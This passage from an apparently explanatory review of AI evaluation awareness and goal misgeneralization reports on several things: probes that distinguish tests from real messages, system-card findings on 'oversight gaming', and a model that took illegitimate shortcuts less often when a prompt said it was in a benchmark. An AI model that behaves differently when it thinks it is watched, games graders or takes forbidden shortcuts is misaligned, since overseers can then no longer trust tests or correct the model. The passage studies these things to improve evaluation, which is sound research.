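A more serious problem is that test questions look different from ordinary messages, since many are multiple-choice questions or neatly worded maths problems. To separate format from purpose, Devbunova had a language model rewrite real users' messages as benchmark questions, and used lines from a dialogue benchmark as tests that look like conversation. The probes used the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, and the table shows the share of each kind of prompt that they classified as a test.

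| Prompt | Ordinary probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Test that looks like a test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test that looks like conversation | 0% | 100% |
| Real message in its original form | 0% | 0% |
| Real message rewritten to look like a test | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe, trained only on the first and third kinds, had learned to detect the format. This is the same problem the robot had with the blue door. Training on all four kinds mostly fixed it, but all the real messages came from one collection, so the better probe might have learned to recognize that collection's typical subjects. Neither probe classified any harmful requests from safety benchmarks as tests.

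This objection applies less to Heidari and colleagues, who found their direction using explicit statements about who was asking, not benchmark questions. But they scored it on benchmark questions and real messages, so differences in format may still have raised the score. The studies show that models detect something that usually accompanies a test. It is still unclear how far this amounts to representing that they are being tested.

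### What developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines "verbalized metagaming" as a model's written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, and "oversight gaming" as acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI cautions that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show about other settings, and that finding no failures doesn't establish reliability. The news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra voiced much more awareness of evaluation than GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes a further increase.

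Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic system card in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment. The model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. More generally, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

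Some evidence suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change what it does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task's prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one line in one environment. The line may also have hinted that shortcuts were unwelcome, in which case the newer model may simply be better at taking hints.

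None of this shows goal misgeneralization. Whether a situation is a test is a fact about the environment, and an agent with exactly the intended goal could know it is being tested and still behave as it would outside a test. OpenAI likewise writes in a separate post that metagaming is not harmful in itself.

There is a plausible link, though. If a model is trained only on graded tasks and the grades are always right, "do what the user wants" and "do what earns a good grade" have the same best policies. Training is then ambiguous in Friedl and colleagues' sense. A model can make its behaviour depend on a grader only if it can tell when a task has one, so better knowledge of the environment makes an additional wrong goal possible. The studies of test awareness described here did not examine whether any model has acquired that goal.

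### When a wrong goal is easier to diagnose

Competence might also make a failure easier to diagnose. The blue-door robot makes the same mistake almost every time the right door is another colour, so one well-chosen delivery could expose the mistake and a few more would show the pattern. If a robot instead fails at random on 1% of its trips, a tester needs about 300 trips for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, and that failure does little to help predict the next. If testers can also read the robot's environment model, diagnosis should be easier still, because they can see which features are worth testing.

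Some of the evidence supports this. Brown and Young's agents chose consistently even between unfamiliar objects. The agent-and-device test identified the policy that walked to the goal's old position, though only once the policy's path was known. In Srivastava and Aqlan's experiment, the monitors that compared the robot's apparent task with its instructions did at least as well on runs where the robot completed the wrong task as on failures in general, but there were only 17 such runs.

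*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a case where researchers could diagnose the problem by reading the agent's policy, which was a decision tree, a readable series of tests on what the agent observes. In the training grid, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned enough to solve that layout but had not learned the general task of finding the goal. The researchers then built test grids with the goal and lava in new places. This is encouraging, but reading a small policy directly is much easier than extracting an environment model from a large network. An agent that works in only one layout may also have a capability failure rather than a wrong goal.

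No published study seems to have measured whether a consistent wrong goal takes fewer tests to diagnose than a random failure. Consistency also helps only if testers think to vary the right feature. Few testers would have thought of the separate colour grids that seem to explain many of the maze agents' choices between gems and lines. A stable goal also helps a tester only if the agent pursues it during tests as well as in deployment.
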